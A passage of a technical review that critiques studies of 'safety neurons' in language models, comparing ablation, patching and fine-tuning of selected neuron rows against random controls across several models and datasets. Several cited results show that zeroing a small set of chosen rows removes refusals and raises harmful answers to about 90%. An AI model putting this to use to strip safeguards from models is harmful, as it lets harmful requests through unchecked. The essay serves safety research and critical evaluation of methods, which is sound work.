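They trained the switches on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The selected sets contain between 7,677 and 10,376 rows, less than 1% of those in the feed-forward layers. They then tested the sets on harmful requests from BeaverTails, a different dataset, and measured the percentage that each version of the model refused:

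| Model | Intact | Only the selected rows | Only the remaining rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.04 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.15 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.63 | 100 | 0 |

Yu, Huang and colleagues describe this as a check on 50 prompts. The figures for the intact models don't quite fit that number, because with 50 prompts every percentage would be a multiple of two. If there were 50 prompts and the model refused all of them, the true refusal rate is probably above 94%.

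The isolated rows can produce refusals on new harmful requests, with the attention layers intact. But they don't reproduce the behaviour of the original models, which complied with most of these requests. Mistral-7B refused more than six times as often with only the selected rows as with all rows. The other rows may normally suppress refusals, or the isolated rows may produce a refusal whatever the request is.

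The training could easily have produced rows that can only write refusals, because it included no harmless requests and so never penalized refusing them. The reported test also uses only harmful requests. Running the isolated rows on both kinds would show whether they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. As with Wang and Veitch's trained edits, training the switches can also assemble a part of the network that produces refusals even if the intact model never uses it that way.

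In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on chat models that already had safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept 1.38% of neurons, under a broad definition, and 0.32% of attention heads (about three of 1,024). The rate of harmful answers fell to 0%, from 0.8% on one dataset and 7.9% on another. They conclude that these neurons and heads are sufficient for safety. However, a model that produces gibberish also gives no harmful answers. They recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper, attributing a 0% attack success rate to the collapse of the model, whose score on school mathematics had also dropped to zero.

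Their test of necessity used a different set, and removing its 0.79% of neurons and 3.03% of attention heads raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. Since this set contains about ten times as many attention heads as the one they kept, the two results do not show that any single set is both necessary and sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching a circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, replacing it with something simpler preserves the behaviour, and the effects hold on new examples. This combination is convincing only if all the tests concern the same components.

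*SafeEvo* tests both necessity and sufficiency on the same kind of set, and its evidence of necessity is stronger. On HarmBench, ablating the selected rows reduced refusals to 0–0.6% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to 88–91%. This rise was larger than the one caused by ablating random sets of the same size.

Another of its results makes this surprising. When Yu, Huang and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, the sets they found had an average overlap of only 0.26, yet each could produce refusals without the others. If these sets were independent alternatives, as in the OR model, ablating one should have left the others working.

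A third toy model can reconcile the two findings. Suppose that refusal requires neuron S and either A or B. The sets {S, A} and {S, B} are then both sufficient, and their overlap is one third. Ablating either set ends refusal because it removes S, but ablating only A or only B leaves refusal intact. The rows that the *SafeEvo* sets share may correspond to S.

Yu, Huang and colleagues suggest that the shared rows may support basic language abilities. That is hard to reconcile with their ablation results, because the models still wrote harmful answers to about nine in ten requests with all the selected rows ablated. Ablating the shared rows and the other selected rows separately would show which part of each set is needed for refusal.

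## Do the neurons serve safety in particular or the model in general?

Ablating a chosen set of neurons usually weakens refusals more than ablating random neurons does. This shows that refusals depend on the chosen neurons, but not that those neurons are specific to refusal, because ablating neurons that the whole model relies on would have the same effect. The evidence for specificity is mixed. Neurons chosen for one task tend to matter more for that task than for others, but training a model to be helpful also changes many of the neurons that safety training changes.

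### How general damage can look like lost safety

General damage to a model can make refusals less likely, as it can any particular kind of text. If an ablated model writes gibberish, a count of stock refusal phrases falls to zero even though the model gives no harmful help. Milder damage can also stop a model from refusing prompts that it only barely refused before.

The simplest control is to ablate a random set of neurons of the same size. This comparison can be unfair if the chosen neurons are concentrated in a few layers, since some layers matter more than others. A layer-matched control fixes this by taking as many random neurons from each layer as the chosen set has there. But the random neurons will mostly be typical ones, and highly active neurons may do more damage when ablated, whatever their role. A stricter control is a set that the same method selects for an unrelated task.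 Researchers can also test the ablated model's fluency and other abilities.

Random neurons are a more demanding control for some interventions than for others. Chen and colleagues matched their random neurons to the safety neurons layer by layer, and found that patching the random ones with their activations from the safer model had no effect on safety. However, safety training had barely changed most neurons' activations, so this patching altered very little. A harder test would use neurons that changed as much when the model was trained for something else as the safety neurons did during safety training.

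### Random removal is not always harmless

When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ablated random neuron rows, compliance with harmful requests rose by no more than three percentage points. Yu, Huang and colleagues found much larger effects in *SafeEvo*. In three models, they ablated their chosen rows and, separately, the same number of random rows from each weight matrix. The table gives the percentage of 159 HarmBench requests that each model refused and the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified as harmful.

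| Model | Outcome | Intact | Chosen rows ablated | Random rows ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refused | 55.4 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refused | 61.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refused | 35.8 | 0.6 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harmful | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, ablating random rows reduced refusals 64% as much as ablating the chosen rows did, and increased harmful answers 56% as much. Without this control, the whole effect of ablating the chosen rows would have seemed to come from which rows were chosen.

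Li and Subramani's measure of necessity corrects for this by subtracting accuracy after the chosen ablation from accuracy after random ablation, then dividing by the intact model's accuracy. With refusal rates in place of accuracy, necessity is 0.68 for Llama, 0.36 for Qwen and 1.16 for Mistral. Mistral's value exceeds 1 because the model refused ten more requests after random ablation than before. If the subtraction started from the intact model's refusal rate instead of the rate after random ablation, all three values would be between 0.98 and 1.

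These values are uncertain because Yu, Huang and colleagues drew only one random set per model. Another draw might have damaged Qwen much less or much more. The type of unit may also contribute to the damage. Some of the rows belong to the matrix that writes a layer's output to the residual stream. Zeroing one of these rows stops every neuron in the layer from writing to one entry of the stream, which is a broader intervention than ablating a single hidden unit.

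They also fine-tuned each model to refuse harmful requests, updating only the chosen rows or, as a control, only an equal number of random rows, with four training runs for each. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench.

| Model | Before training | Chosen rows trained | Random rows trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
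| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

Training random rows produced 63% to 79% of the improvement that training the chosen rows did. The chosen rows still had an advantage. In Llama, the worst run with chosen rows gave fewer harmful answers (8.8%) than the best of 18 runs with random rows (11.3%). But most of the benefit did not depend on which rows were trained, so making a model safer by training a small set of rows is weak evidence that those rows had a special role before training.

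### Checks of fluency and other abilities

Chen and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Wikipedia articles, patching in the safety neurons' activations raised perplexity from 5.1 to 5.6 in the Llama-2 base model and left it at 5.4 in the SFT model. The increases in Mistral and Gemma were between 0.1 and 0.4. Patching therefore did no gross damage, but this is only weak evidence that the neurons serve safety in particular. The copied activations came from a working model with similar perplexity, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles would not show a change in how the model answers ordinary questions.

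Researchers can also check for side effects by training only a set of safety neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that their method for doing this, SN-Tune, does not compromise general capabilities. But when Yu, Huang and colleagues reimplemented it, training lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K from 50.3% to 31.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 83.1% to 70.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused more of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest that superficially resemble harmful ones. Llama's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 86.4%, and Qwen's rose from 5.2% to 42.0%.

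This shows that training a small set of safety neurons can affect much more than safety. It does not refute the original result, because Yu, Huang and colleagues used SN-Tune as a baseline for their own method, changed the rule for selecting neurons, and started from different models.

Their own method looked far more specific, since the Llama model refused only 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training. However, the same training lowered the share of harmful answers only from 64.5% to 62.0% on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, compared with a drop from 50.3% to 5.7% on HarmBench. The model may therefore have avoided needless refusals on XSTest partly because training had little effect on how it answers that style of prompt.

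### Neurons chosen for other tasks

Li and Subramani made the most systematic comparison between sets chosen for different tasks. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating true-or-false expressions
- completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
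- answering school science questions from ARC Easy
- answering harder ones from ARC Challenge

For each task, they used 1,000 examples to choose the circuit and 200 held-out examples to measure the effects of ablation. They chose circuits twice, once with whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) as the units and once with individual neurons. Each time, they scored every unit on each example and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits.

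To measure consistency, they calculated what fraction of an example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i and S is the circuit for the task, then

reuse = average over i of (number of units in both S and Cᵢ) / (number of units in Cᵢ)

They calculate the specificity gap by measuring how many percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, then subtracting its average loss when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. The results below use zero ablation and cover both scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

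| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits were not specific to their tasks. Much the same components recurred across tasks as well as across examples, and ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits from EAP-IG shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, which suggests a general role. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

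Neuron circuits had the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's, but few neurons recurred across examples. The top 10% of neurons in Qwen3-4B is about 35,000, so 4% reuse would mean that only about 1,400 neurons in a typical example's circuit belong to the task's circuit.

Ablating even task-specific sets of neurons considerably reduced accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating neurons chosen for another task still removed 26% to 31%. The sets averaged 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. If a similar ablation reduced refusals by a quarter, that would therefore be weak evidence that the neurons have anything to do with safety.

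The neurons that recur may also represent what the examples have in common rather than what determines the answer. On the task of naming the recipient, ablating the recurring neurons did not lower accuracy. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder latents. Ablating the latents that recurred across examples again had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

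### What carries over to refusal

None of the six tasks concerns safety, and all have short, fixed answers. Refusals could well be more consistent, because most begin with one of a few stock phrases whatever the request. The specificity gap of nearly 30 points therefore shows that sets of neurons can be specific to a task, but it doesn't show that published safety neurons are specific to refusal. To test whether they are, researchers could use the same selection method to find neurons for arithmetic or translation, ablate them, and count refusals.

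The low reuse of neurons also raises a question about Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' sets. When Li and Subramani required neurons to appear in 85% of the examples' circuits instead of half, reuse fell to almost zero. Yet in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than 2,000 rows passed Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' threshold on all 200 harmful queries.

One explanation is that harmful requests have more in common than addition problems do. Another is that the studies score neurons differently. Li and Subramani compare each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, so a neuron gets a score of zero if it is equally active on both prompts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues do not use such a comparison to exclude general-purpose rows. These rows probably do not make up most of their sets, though, because ablating the sets did little damage to general accuracy.

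### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO on seven datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. For each dataset, they ranked the neurons by how much their activations had changed. In Llama-2, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated with each other but much less similar to those for reasoning and information extraction.

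The lower correlations suggest that which neurons DPO changes depends partly on what the model is being trained to do. The datasets range from 740 pairs of answers to nearly 350,000, but size alone cannot explain the pattern in Llama-2, because the smallest dataset was one of the two on safety. In Gemma, the ranking for that dataset was anomalous, which Chen and colleagues attribute to insufficient training.

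About 15,000 neurons were in the top sets for both harmlessness and helpfulness. If each set contained 20,000 neurons, as in the main experiments, the overlap (shared neurons divided by the neurons in either set) was 0.6. Two random sets of that size in Llama-2-7B would have an overlap of about 0.03.

They then patched the shared neurons' activations from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for harmlessness. In Llama-2, this raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 and the cost score, which is higher for more harmful text, by 9.7. Patching in the other direction lowered the helpfulness score by 3.5 and the cost score by 12.9. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. The shared neurons can therefore make a model either safer or more helpful, depending on their activations. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often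 accompanies safety training.

Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar overlap in their reward models. The 10% of neurons most active for helpfulness and the 10% most active for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for layer-matched random sets. Random sets drawn from the whole network would overlap by only about 5%, so the neurons' distribution across layers explains much of the overlap. Some of the rest may come from neurons that are highly active on almost any text, since both reward models started from the same pretrained model.

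They also trained reward models on both objectives together and ablated the shared and unshared neurons separately. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons ablated | Safety tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The overlap is 50%, so the shared group is twice as large as either of the others, but its effect on safety tasks was more than eight times as large. The neurons unique to harmlessness had little effect, and hardly more on safety tasks than on helpfulness tasks.

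Tanwar and Atanasova then patched the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the combined one. They scored the result +1 when the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 when the directions were opposite. The average was −0.50 on safety tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, which supports the idea that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.04, so there was no clear conflict.

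Their evidence that some neurons promote one objective and suppress the other is less convincing. They ablated each single-objective model's own neurons, and general damage to the model could produce the same pattern. The figures below are accuracies on XSTest prompts, where guessing would again give 50%.

| Model | Prompts to refuse, intact | Ablated | Prompts to answer, intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
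| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 71.2% | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 27.5% | 91.4% | 70.1% |

The intact harmlessness models almost always preferred the refusal, even when answering was correct. Ablation lowered their accuracy on prompts they should refuse and raised it on prompts they should answer, which would happen if the neurons promoted harmlessness and suppressed helpfulness. But all four figures moved towards 50%, which would also happen if ablation only weakened the models' preferences. Tanwar and Atanasova report that ablation did push the scores closer to zero.

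### Which outcome counts as lost safety?

How important a set of neurons seems also depends on how researchers measure the outcome. They may compare the scores of refusal and compliance words, count refusal phrases, use a classifier to judge the response, or check whether the response would help someone cause harm. These measures can give different results. In *Perturbation Probing*, ablation eliminated most stock refusals but produced very few harmful answers. A 2026 audit of interventions on single neurons raises the same problem.

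In *SafeEvo*, random ablation of Llama-3-8B reduced refusals from 88 to 60 out of 159, but harmful responses rose only from 77 to 78. The ablation therefore did substantial damage to safety as measured by refusals, but almost none as measured by the classifier that counts harmful responses. After the ablation, at least 21 responses were neither refusals nor harmful, and they may have been irrelevant or incoherent.

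The two measures can also overlap. For the intact model, refusals and harmful responses add up to 165, so at least six of the 159 responses counted as both. Yu, Huang and colleagues looked for refusals only in the first 150 characters, so a response that began with a refusal and then gave harmful content could count as both.

The classifier may also label instructions harmful even if they are wrong and would not work, which is a particular concern when ablation could have damaged the model's knowledge. After ablation of the chosen rows, it labelled 88% to 91% of responses harmful. This shows that the models had largely stopped withholding such content, but it doesn't measure how useful the content was.

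Chen and colleagues average their cost score over responses, so a fall from −5 to −15 counts as much as one from 5 to −5. Only the second crosses zero, the threshold they use elsewhere to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. They also limited responses to 128 tokens in these tests, so the score would not reflect any harmful content that came later.

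## Do different datasets and methods find the same neurons?

Applying one method to different collections of harmful prompts usually yields overlapping sets of neurons, but different methods can select almost entirely different sets from the same prompts. Low overlap counts against the claim that a behaviour depends on one unique set of neurons, but several different sets may each be able to change the behaviour.

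### Reading an overlap score

An overlap score divides the number of components found in every set by the number found in at least one, so two equally large sets that share two-thirds of their members score only 0.5. The score also falls as researchers add more sets, even if a stable core exists. For example, if every dataset yields the same 800 neurons plus 200 that no other dataset yields, two sets score 800/1,200, or 0.67, while ten score 800/2,800, or 0.29.

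The overlap expected by chance falls much faster as more sets are compared. If each set contains a random 1% of a model's neurons, two sets overlap by about 0.005, and ten will almost certainly have no neuron in common. A score of 0.29 for ten sets is therefore far above chance, but any method that favours highly active neurons would also score above chance, because it would keep finding some of the same neurons whatever the prompts are about.

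### One method, ten datasets

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set three conditions for a genuine "safety region". Changing the region should change how safely the model behaves, the change should leave other abilities intact, and different datasets should lead to the same region. Earlier work had mostly tested the first two conditions, so they tested the third, using four published methods with ten datasets each. For each method, one dataset came from the original study, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions with answers.

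One of the four methods was the neuron-row method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, run with 200 harmful queries from each dataset. Li and colleagues also ran it on harmless queries and removed the rows selected for those queries from all ten safety sets. The table gives the overlap before and after this removal. It also gives the possible share of each set that is common to all ten, assuming the sets are equally large.

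| Model | Overlap | Common share of each set | Overlap after removal | Common share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 64–94% | 0.16 | 17–66% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 61–93% | 0.19 | 21–70% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 60–93% | 0.17 | 19–67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 51–90% | 0.14 | 15–62% |

For ten sets with overlap J, the common share is lowest, at 10J/(9 + J), if every row not shared by all ten sets appears in nine of them. It is highest, at 10J/(1 + 9J), if each of those rows appears in only one set.

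Li and colleagues describe the overlap before removal as low to moderate, and argue that a method meeting their third condition would score 1. But a method that relies on samples of 200 queries is unlikely to reach 1, and an overlap of 0.62 is compatible with sets that are 94% the same. These scores alone are therefore weak evidence against a stable core.

The rows that the method finds consistently are mostly ones that also contribute strongly on harmless queries. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 62% of the rows that appeared in any of the ten sets appeared in all ten, and 38% did not. Removing the rows that are also important on harmless queries can only shrink that 38%. For the overlap to drop to 0.16, the common rows must therefore have shrunk from 62% to at most 38% × 0.16/0.84, or about 7%, of the original rows. This means at least 88% of the common rows were also important on harmless queries.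 The same calculation gives lower bounds of 82% to 85% for the other three models.

This is hard to reconcile with the small loss of general accuracy when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ablated their sets. The sets may differ in size, since Li and colleagues followed the published code and kept a fixed number of top-scoring rows per matrix for each query. A row can also contribute strongly to harmless text without being essential for it. A neuron that is important on harmless queries can still have a role in safety, because it can take part in both with different activations, as Chen and colleagues found for safety and helpfulness.

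Li and colleagues also tested SNIP and Wanda, the two scores for single weights that Wei and colleagues had used. Across models and cut-offs, the overlap between ten sets was 0.28 to 0.46 for SNIP and 0.55 to 0.72 for Wanda. The cut-off made a large difference. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the SNIP overlap was 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and 0.42 for the top 9%. Wanda is probably more consistent because it depends partly on the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset.

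Another of the methods selects weights in LoRA matrices, pairs of small matrices whose product adjusts a model's weights during fine-tuning. Its overlap between datasets was 0.39 in Llama-3-8B and 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.01 in Mistral-7B. Different pairs of matrices can have the same product, so a low overlap may exaggerate how differently the datasets changed the model.

### Prompts from a different source

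The fall in overlap depended on which datasets were added, not just on how many. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time, after removing the rows used for harmless queries. A last dataset from the same source as the eight before it lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, while the original study's dataset, when added last, lowered it by 23.7%, from about 0.25 to 0.19.

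Pairwise comparisons, which don't depend on the number of datasets, showed the same pattern. The neuron set from the original dataset overlapped with each of the other nine by at least 0.10 less than any two of those nine overlapped with each other. The set of neurons shared across samples from one source therefore stabilizes, but adding prompts from another source shrinks it. Li and colleagues conclude that the overlap does not converge, but with only one dataset from a different source, we can't tell whether adding more would keep shrinking the shared set.

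The topic of the prompts does not seem to be the main reason that sets of neuron rows differ. Li and colleagues built 12 datasets, each covering one category of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or copyright, and tested whether datasets that were more similar in meaning also had more overlap in their selected rows. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.28, so similarity in meaning accounted for at most 8% of the variation in overlap. Differences in phrasing or length might matter more. The correlation was stronger for single weights, at 0.51 to 0.77, but it was based on only five categories (ten pairs), and some values were not statistically significant.

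### Safety layers

Li and colleagues could not reproduce one of the four methods, a two-stage search for a few consecutive "safety layers." The first stage, which finds the layers where a model's internal states on harmful and harmless queries begin to diverge, gave similar results on all ten datasets in four models.

The second stage narrows the range by scaling the weights of some layers up or down and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the model refuses. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Their count for the unmodified Llama 2 did not match the published one. Depending on the set of questions, the range of layers with the largest effect ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3.

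The models begin to distinguish harmful from harmless queries at a consistent depth, but the attempt to pinpoint the layers that control refusal gave inconsistent results.

### Evidence that the sets are stable

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, say their safety neurons emerge stably. They repeated supervised fine-tuning and DPO with five random seeds and ranked the neurons after each run. Both the overlap of the selected neurons and the correlation between the rankings exceeded 95%. Patching the neurons also had similar effects on safety in all five runs.

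This rules out the neurons being an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they are the only possible set, because the base model, training data and selection method stayed the same. The training method, (IA)³, learns only one factor per neuron, so a new seed probably changed little besides the order of the examples.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues selected neurons using prompts from BeaverTails, HH-Harmless and JailbreakLLMs, and prompts about helpfulness and reasoning. Neurons selected with similar types of prompt had similar effects when patched, and those selected with safety prompts worked best. The experiment compared only the effects of these sets, and sets with very few neurons in common can have similar effects.

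*NeST* also reports stable sets of neurons. When only the random seed for training the probe changed, the selected neurons overlapped by 90.5% in one Llama model and 87.6% in another. The overlap was also high between different harmful datasets, but these were all paired with the same harmless prompts, which made the datasets more alike than if the harmless prompts had changed too. *NeST* attributes the remaining variation to redundant neurons and to neurons close to the selection threshold.

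Some researchers now make stability a criterion for selecting neurons. *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a method for generating test prompts, trains a linear classifier on many resampled versions of the training data. Each time, it picks the neurons with the largest weights, about 120 out of 14,336 in a layer. The final set contains only neurons that are picked consistently and whose weights always have the same sign. This is sensible for a detector because it removes neurons that looked predictive by luck. But a consistent association with harmful prompts does not establish that a neuron affects the model's response.

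### Stable rankings can be causally wrong

A ranking can be perfectly reproducible and still fail to identify the neurons that matter. For example, ranking neurons by their position in the model's files would give the same result on every dataset.

Eswar and colleagues tested this with seven ways of ranking neuron rows: random order, weight size, Wanda, average activation, two attribution methods, and a consensus of those two. The attribution methods, integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divide a model's output among its components. IG adds up how sensitive the output is to each component as the input changes from a blank one to the real one. LRP works backwards from the output, dividing it among components one layer at a time.

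If a ranking is right, zeroing the rows at the bottom should do little damage. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the bottom 30% and measured perplexity (higher is worse). They also compared the ranking each method produced from eight texts with the one it produced from 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Overlap of the selected 30% | Perplexity after zeroing the bottom 30% |
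|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Consensus of IG and LRP | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

Wanda and average activation gave the most stable rankings but the worst results. Removing the rows they ranked as unimportant raised perplexity above 100,000, which means that the model collapsed. Removing random rows caused a similar collapse, with a perplexity of 762,286. The rows that Wanda and average activation rank as unimportant therefore include many that the model needs to function. Both rankings rely on quantities that vary little from text to text, so they are stable whether or not those quantities track importance. The higher overlap that Li and colleagues found for Wanda than for SNIP is therefore not by itself a reason to trust Wanda more.

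All five rankings had correlations above 0.9. IG was both more stable than LRP and better at finding rows the model could function without, so stability did not in itself make a ranking worse. But stability cannot replace intervening on the neurons.

### Installing refusal by removing rows

Eswar and colleagues then used the rankings to make chat models refuse more often. They zeroed rows that promote compliance with harmful requests, whereas most of the studies discussed so far ablate neurons that promote refusal.

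They took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of five topics. On each prompt, they used attribution to estimate each row's contribution to the gap between refusal and compliance words. A row scored highly if it pushed towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and its score was reduced if it was important for ordinary text. They then zeroed the highest-scoring rows and counted refusals on 500 new harmful prompts per topic.

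In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, depending on the attribution method. The model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless prompts. The reported rates are the best of 36 combinations of settings, but with 500 prompts the selection bias should be small compared with the effect.

As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer, using three random sets. They ran this control for one model and one attribution method, LRP.

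| Topic | Rows zeroed | Refused, chosen rows | Refused, random rows (average) | Refused, random rows (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 39% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Zeroing the chosen rows clearly has a different effect from zeroing random ones, but the gaps between them overstate how much refusal the method adds. The intact model already refused 49% of the requests about hate. Zeroing the chosen rows raised that rate by 33 percentage points, while zeroing random rows lowered it by 21, which produces the 54-point gap.

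The medical and legal results need even more caution. Zeroing the chosen 10% of rows reduced accuracy on school mathematics to zero and lowered the score on general knowledge questions by about 45 percentage points. Zeroing random rows probably did more damage. In two smaller Llama models, zeroing a random 10% raised perplexity from below 17 to above 7,000, at which point a model can hardly write a coherent refusal. Unlike the random control, the selection protected rows that matter for ordinary text, so a fairer control would use random rows with equally low importance for ordinary text.

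The edits had substantial side effects for hate and crime too. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. The refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even though refusals were rare on the original harmless prompts.

Selecting rows by average activation lowered refusals of requests about hate from 49% to 12%, the opposite of the intended effect. This was apparently because the most active rows included some that the model needs in order to refuse.

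### Two methods, two nearly separate sets

IG and LRP both found rows whose removal makes the model refuse, but the rows were mostly different. For every model and topic, only 3% to 6% of the combined rows from the two methods' top 1% sets were in both sets, so about 6% to 11% of the rows in one set were also in the other. With random sets, about 0.5% of the combined rows would be in both.

Changing the method affected the result more than some changes of topic did. With LRP in Qwen3-8B, the rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests by 0.287. The overlap between these two groups of topics was at most 0.13. Neither attribution method was best on every model. IG gave a higher refusal rate than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two were even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

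Eswar and colleagues infer that many small sets of rows would be enough to install refusal, and they link this redundancy to evidence for several separate refusal directions. They "make no claim of necessity or uniqueness", and note that calling the top rows the mechanism of refusal would require evidence that those rows are necessary.

Their inference about redundancy is plausible but incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets share roughly 1,300 rows, which could cause much of the effect in both. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would show whether they do. A model that can already refuse may also do so whenever something weakens its tendency to comply. Many different interventions could therefore cause refusal even if the intact model does not have many separate mechanisms for refusing.

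### Hallucination neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) applies a fuller set of checks to the same kind of claim, this time about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a tiny group of feed-forward neurons both predicts and influences hallucinations. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues adapted that method and applied it to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 348,160 feed-forward neurons.

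They had the models answer each question ten times and kept only the questions for which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained a linear classifier on the neurons' contributions to their layers' output to distinguish the two groups. The training used an L1 penalty, which sets most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. They counted the neurons with nonzero weights, between two and ten in each run, as hallucination neurons.

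An L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily among neurons that behave alike. Suppose that neurons A and B always have the same activation and that the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weight is all on A, all on B, or split equally, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron appears in the result. An L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the weights, is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron but only ½ if both share it equally, so the classifier keeps both.

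Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for claims about small sets of neurons:

- Correlation: a warning sign is that more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron.
- Resampling: they repeat the selection on at least five resampled versions of the data, and an average overlap below 0.7 is a warning sign.
- Choice of penalty: they repeat the selection with an L2 penalty, and it is a warning sign if fewer than half of the neurons reappear.
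- Intervention: changing the selected neurons' activations should affect the behaviour more than changing random neurons in the same layers.
- Other datasets and models: separate searches should find some of the same neurons.

The table gives the results of the first three for Gemma 3 4B on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people typed into a search engine (NQ-Open).

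| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Reappeared with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 were highly correlated with unselected ones. Chance probably doesn't explain this, even though each neuron had almost 350,000 possible matches. The highest of that many correlations would typically be around 0.33 if the activations were unrelated and normally distributed across 200 independent examples. But a correlation only shows that another neuron carries similar information. That neuron's value vector may be quite different, so it may predict hallucinations well but be a poor substitute for causing them.

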